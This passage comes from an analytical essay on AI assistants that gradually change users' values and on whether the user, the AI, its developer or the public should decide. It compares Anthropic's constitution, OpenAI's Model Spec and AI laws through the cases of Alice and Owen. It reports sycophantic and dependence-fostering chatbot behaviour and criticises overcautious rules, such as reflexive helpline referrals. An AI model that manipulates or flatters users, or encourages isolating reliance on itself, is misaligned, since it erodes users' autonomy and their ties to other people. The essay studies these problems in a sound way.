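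The same delay would be useless in mania, which can last for weeks, so a manic patient could confirm the decision the next morning and mean it. It would not protect the soothed Alice either, because her new attitude lasts. A waiting period can separate brief preferences from lasting ones, but it can't show how a lasting one came about.

For such a change, confirmation by a third party is more useful, and medicine relies on it heavily. The Dutch rules call for independent doctors, and King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* recommends independent review as a safeguard. Alice has an extra reason to want a third party, because her assistant may have caused her change of mind. Doctors don't normally cause the dementia or mania that sets a directive against a patient's present wishes. Her assistant should therefore not be the only judge of whether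 she meant the change. A friend or her own doctor could remind her of what she once wanted and ask why she no longer wants it.

That would be excessive for one burger, and few people would want a friend to hear about every craving. It makes more sense when Alice wants to abandon the instruction for good. The third party can also pressure her. One of the survey's respondents, whose family was very controlling, was daunted by the idea of being committed to a directive forever. A domineering husband could use the role to keep Alice on a diet she had sincerely given up. So the third party should be able to question her and ask for a short delay, but if she still wants to cancel after that, the assistant should let her.

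## Who decides: the person, the AI, its developer or the public

If Alice can cancel her instruction, she has the final say, even if the assistant has spent months changing what she wants. The final say could instead go to the assistant, the company that trained it, or the public, acting through laws and regulators. Any of them could overrule either what she wants or how she chooses to get it.

### Paternalism about means and about ends

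Pettigrew distinguishes two kinds of government paternalism. A means paternalist thinks a government may steer people towards better ways of getting what they already want. An ends paternalist thinks it may also steer them towards aims it considers better than their own. A civil servant who lists the salads first on a library's cafeteria menu is practising means paternalism if the diners want a long life but keep giving in to chips. The same act is ends paternalism if few of the diners care about a long life and the civil servant thinks they should.

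Thaler and Sunstein mostly defend nudges about means, which are easier to justify because the person supplies the goal. An assistant that reminds Alice of her diet while she still cares about her health is also nudging her about means. But the distinction between means and ends is only reliable while her ends stay the same. In Pettigrew's Happy Parent case, the government nudges someone towards an end they don't have, knowing that they will come to have it as a result. Pettigrew writes that a means paternalist would be horrified. Yet once the person loves the child, any further nudge towards good parenting only helps with means. A company could likewise make its users want more of its product and then help them get it, and a regulator who looked only at the second step would see good service.

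### The case for each authority

Alice knows things about her life that nobody else does, such as how much comfort she gets from a burger after a bad day. She also has to live with the result of the decision. Many people would let her make it even if someone else could predict the outcome better, just as they would let a man marry someone all his friends think is wrong for him.

The assistant may already have shaped the judgement Alice would use. If being influenced disqualified her from deciding, it would disqualify everyone. Parents, employers and advertisers have shaped the judgement of the engineers and legislators who would decide in her place, many of whom use the same assistants. A more convincing objection is that Alice's approval is poor evidence about the particular influence that produced it. That gives others a reason to investigate the influence and to reject her approval as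 the company's defence, but not a general power to overrule her.

An AI that has learned from millions of conversations might predict regret better than a person in the middle of a quarrel can. Suppose it could tell that seven in ten people who send a certain kind of angry message wish within a week that they hadn't. The sender would want to know that, but it is a weaker reason to block the message than to warn the sender, because blocking would also stop the three in ten who would have been glad they sent it. Regret is also a poor guide when values change, so an AI trained only to avoid it could learn that soothing an angry person is safe.

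Nobody has given the AI a mandate either, except where a user has, as Alice did with her first instruction. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith give other reasons for an AI to hesitate before acting on its own judgement. Claude often sees only part of a situation, can't always check what people tell it, may be the target of deception, and can repeat one mistake across many conversations. Askell and Carlsmith are discussing an AI that finds evidence of fraud, but the same limits apply to one that suspects a user is drifting away from her values.

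The developer can quickly change how an AI treats everyone. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. Askell and Carlsmith add that Anthropic can see patterns across many conversations that no single one would reveal. But developers earn money when people use their products, and the constitution describes Claude as "central to Anthropic's commercial success".

Self-interest can also make a company too cautious. A company afraid of lawsuits might have its chatbot give a widower a helpline number every time he mentioned his wife. Askell and Carlsmith consider a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't help the person. They worry that training Claude on such a rule would teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

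Only the public can bind every company, including those that would win customers by ignoring good practice. It also includes the people a user's choices affect, such as a partner or children. But a majority could impose its own tastes. Most voters might find it sad that someone prefers a chatbot to the neighbours and so forbid it, as majorities have forbidden other people's religions and love affairs. This worry applies much more to laws about what people may want than to laws about what companies may do to them. A ban on secretly making users dependent, for example, protects people who love their chatbots as well as people who don't see the appeal.

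### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. They point out that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long run. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to.

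On their account, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so depending on Claude for it is fine unless they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

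This standard has the weaknesses of any appeal to an idealised self, which Carlsmith set out in 2021. The coding example avoids these weaknesses because nearly any way of reflecting gives the same answer. But someone who has come to prefer Claude's company to that of their friends might endorse that preference now but have rejected it a year ago, and the standard doesn't specify which reflection counts. Askell and Carlsmith partly fill the gap by telling Claude to draw on what people already know about being good for someone. People generally see flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as harmful, and moralising as disrespectful.

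Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. They say Claude should be suspicious if it is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. On the first day, Alice would have been upset to learn what her assistant was going to do. By the sixth month she might not be, so this test works better if it is based on how the person would have reacted before the influence began. The test also covers only what Claude is trying to do, so it would miss soothing that had become a habit through training.

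OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. If two messages at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence, so Alice's request for a burger would cancel her instruction to refuse it if she had given that instruction earlier in the same conversation. The rule in effect favours the later self, though OpenAI probably adopted it to keep conversations workable rather than because of a theory about changing selves.

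One of OpenAI's guidelines covers conversations that seem to conflict with long-term goals the user expressed earlier. The model should point out the conflict briefly and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is fed up with missing promotions, plans to quit the next day and wants a resignation letter. The user has previously said that they are saving for a home and want a stable income. In the approved reply, the model mentions these goals and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI marks a reply that simply supplies the letter as a violation.

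This is means paternalism, since the user supplied both goals. But OpenAI also tells the model to assume by default that people's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. That assumption is a mild form of ends paternalism toward a user who has never mentioned these goals and doesn't much care about them.

Askell and Carlsmith would probably have Claude handle the resignation a little differently. They write that when someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns but still try to fix the bug that way. By analogy, Claude could write the letter and also mention the savings. A user who had planned to quit for months would find this less irritating than OpenAI's pause, but someone writing at midnight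 after a bad meeting might be glad of the pause.

| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When should the model raise a concern? | When the user's long-term wellbeing is at stake | When a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, some of which the model assumes |
| Who decides after that? | The user, on matters within their own life | The user |
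| What about emotional reliance? | Claude may give support, and should care that the user has other sources of it | The model may not weaken the user's ties to other people |
| What influence is off limits? | Deception, and persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses | Steering the user in pursuit of the model's own agenda |

OpenAI is stricter about companionship than about careers. A root rule added in October 2025 forbids any relationship with the user that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The word "desire" is unusual because most of the Model Spec tells the model to serve whatever users want, within limits, while this rule protects one particular want from change. Users can't waive a root rule, however carefully they have thought about their choice. Someone who prefers solitude could fairly complain that OpenAI has decided what is good for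 them. OpenAI could answer that the rule restricts only the assistant, and that the person is still free to avoid people on their own.

The companies that write these rules can also change them. According to Lawfare, the values in Anthropic's constitution take precedence over any other instruction or policy from the company or a user. But Askell and Carlsmith expect the document to change in important ways, and Anthropic decides how. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since October 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update with more guidance on how the model should relate to teenagers.

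### Whether the models comply

Both companies assess their own models, and both admit that the models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models in use did not yet fully reflect the document. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, reported early results from the company's tests of adherence, which showed progress over time and room for improvement. Anthropic promises to describe where its models fall short in its system cards, the reports it publishes about them.

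Sharma and colleagues' large study of Claude conversations can't show whether the constitution works, because it covers a week in December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the document. It does suggest that good principles aren't enough, because a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage disempowering ones. The rise in disempowerment potential among rated conversations was clearest after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, because the kinds of people who leave ratings, or their trust in AI, may also have changed.

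OpenAI's rule about the desire for human company is especially hard to test. A grader can tell from one reply whether a chatbot claims to understand a user better than their friends do. But to find out whether it has weakened the user's wish to see those friends, researchers have to follow people for months and compare them with users of a different chatbot. Kirk and colleagues needed a month of daily conversations to detect a greater interest in AI companionship. A company that releases a new model every few weeks can't finish such a study before each release, so it would have to continue the study afterwards and be willing to withdraw a model that did badly.

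### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To find a breach of its main rule on manipulation, a regulator has to establish several things together:

| Element | The difficulty in Alice's case |
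|---|---|
| The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Alice could read every soothing remark, and the developers can reply that nobody designed the assistant to manipulate her |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Alice may know all the facts about her diet and simply mind them less |
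| The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | She might have given up on the diet anyway |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | One burger does no significant harm, though years of them might |

The Act doesn't exclude a change just because it is slow. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the articles, mention harms that build up over time and state that a company need not have intended the harm. But the article concerns decisions people make with impaired judgement, and someone whose values have changed can make a clear-headed, well-informed decision by their new values. They are also unlikely to complain, so a regulator might never hear of the case.

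A second rule in Article 5 covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique, so it better fits an openly affectionate chatbot. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness isn't on the list, though many lonely people are old, disabled or poor, and a lawyer could argue that severe isolation is a social situation.

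In the United States, New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a way of detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that.

California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per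 violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on their referrals to crisis services.

Both laws address suicide and the risk that users will mistake a chatbot for a person, and California's also has protections for children. Neither stops a company from making an adult want its chatbot more and other people less. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps to keep their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed that requirement.

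### A companion who is always there

Imagine Owen, who, at sixty, has moved to a new town after a divorce. He asks a companion chatbot to be available all day, to wake him, talk to him over meals and message him if he has been quiet for an hour. He also tells it that he hopes to make friends in the town, and a neighbour has invited him to a weekly card game.

Six months later, Owen has stopped going to the card game, because an evening with the chatbot is easier. He says he no longer wants friends in town and is happier than he has been in years.

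| Who decides | First day | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | The chatbot should be available all day | It should carry on and stop mentioning the card game |
| An AI that tries to minimise his regret | Agrees | Carries on, because he probably won't regret it |
| A developer that earns more when he talks more | Agrees, and sells him a more expensive plan | Has the chatbot message him more often |
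| A developer that follows OpenAI's root rule | Agrees, but the chatbot never presents itself as a substitute for friends | Has the chatbot support his ties to other people, even if he would rather it didn't |
| The public, through New York's law | Allows it, with regular reminders that he is not talking to a human | Allows it on the same terms |

On the first day, all of them would give Owen what he asked for. OpenAI's rules on companionship don't limit hours of use. In one reply OpenAI approves, the assistant responds warmly to a lonely user, offers to talk and asks what would help most. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says it wishes it could hold the user and calls them special. If Owen talked to the chatbot for sixteen hours straight, New York's law would require about five reminders after the opening notice.

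The disagreement begins only once Owen wants something different, which is also when his own judgement is hardest to interpret. He may have given the card players a fair chance and found them dull, or the chatbot's hourly messages during the game may have made him want to go home. An AI that tried to protect his health would have little evidence to guide it, since the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found no average benefit or harm from friendlier versions. OpenAI's rule doesn't settle the disagreement either, because it applies only if the chatbot caused the change.

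Under Anthropic's approach, Owen could overrule the chatbot's suggestions about cards if he would, on reflection, endorse his reliance on it, but he couldn't waive OpenAI's rule. He could reasonably resent that if he had lost interest in the card players for his own reasons, but the company can't easily tell whether he has.

A stricter public might cap everyone at two hours a day. That could send Owen back to his neighbours, but a housebound woman with no neighbours to visit would lose most of her company.

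If Owen were fifteen, he would have much less say. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a teenage version with stronger protections and extra controls for parents. OpenAI automatically moves users into this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Few people object to ends paternalism towards children, whose values are still forming. But the system will sometimes mistake an adult for a child, and that adult will then lose authority.

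### Ways to share the decision

Owen's remark about making friends is useful because it lets others help him without choosing his goals for him. If the chatbot mentions the card game, it is serving a goal he set himself. An app could ask every new user for such goals on the first day, before it has influenced them. But a menu that offered "someone to talk to" and "someone who's always there", with no mention of other people, would already steer their answers.

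Goals also need reviewing, for the same reason that Alice's instruction needed an expiry date. OpenAI's rule for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would suit this purpose. An agent and its user must agree which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend and when it must ask. The agreement must include a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. A companion app could show Owen his original words every three months and ask whether he still means them. OpenAI warns that people who get too many confirmation requests may start to approve them automatically, which is a reason not to ask every week.

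A review can show that Owen has dropped his goal, but not why. An outside audit of many users could come closer to an explanation. Suppose 2,000 people want more friends, and the company randomly gives half of them a very affectionate chatbot and half a plainer one. After six months, 400 people in the first group have dropped the goal, compared with 250 in the second. Dull card players can't account for the difference, because both groups met them equally often at the start. The auditor still couldn't tell whether Owen was one of the extra 150, but could tell the company that its affectionate version had changed what people wanted.

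Such an audit would need access to company data, protection for users' privacy and someone other than the company to choose the measures. The reports that California requires won't provide this because they concern suicide prevention. An auditor's figures also wouldn't establish that losing interest in friends was bad for the 150 people. The public has a better claim than the company or its auditor to decide which changes in users the company must prevent.

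Companies have begun to consult the public about how their models behave by default. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

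The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five people endorsed OpenAI's rules, since participants never read the Model Spec as a whole. The AI that applied it had also already learned from human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to theirs. OpenAI acknowledges other limits. All participants had to read English, and the company did not check its final proposals with them. They also judged replies in isolation, without weighing trade-offs such as the effect of erotica on emotional reliance.

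OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and rejected some on principle or as impractical. The company also wrote that public input was less likely to change rules higher in its ranking of authority. The rule about human relationships, which OpenAI added two months later, is at the top of that ranking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for AI that more people can "help shape", which accurately describes the public's advisory role in the consultation.

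A legislature could go further and require companies to follow the result of a consultation or explain publicly why they hadn't. The law would then need to give some protection to people with unpopular ways of life. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Rights to privacy and freedom of thought would give Owen some defence against a majority that disliked how he spends his evenings, but they are too general to determine how often his chatbot should message him.

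To cover changes in people's values, a consultation would have to ask about months of use instead of single replies, and include both people who had lived with a companion chatbot for a year and people who had never tried one. The long-term users would know what living with a chatbot was like, but it might have changed them. People who had never tried one would be free of that influence, though they might be judging something they had only imagined.
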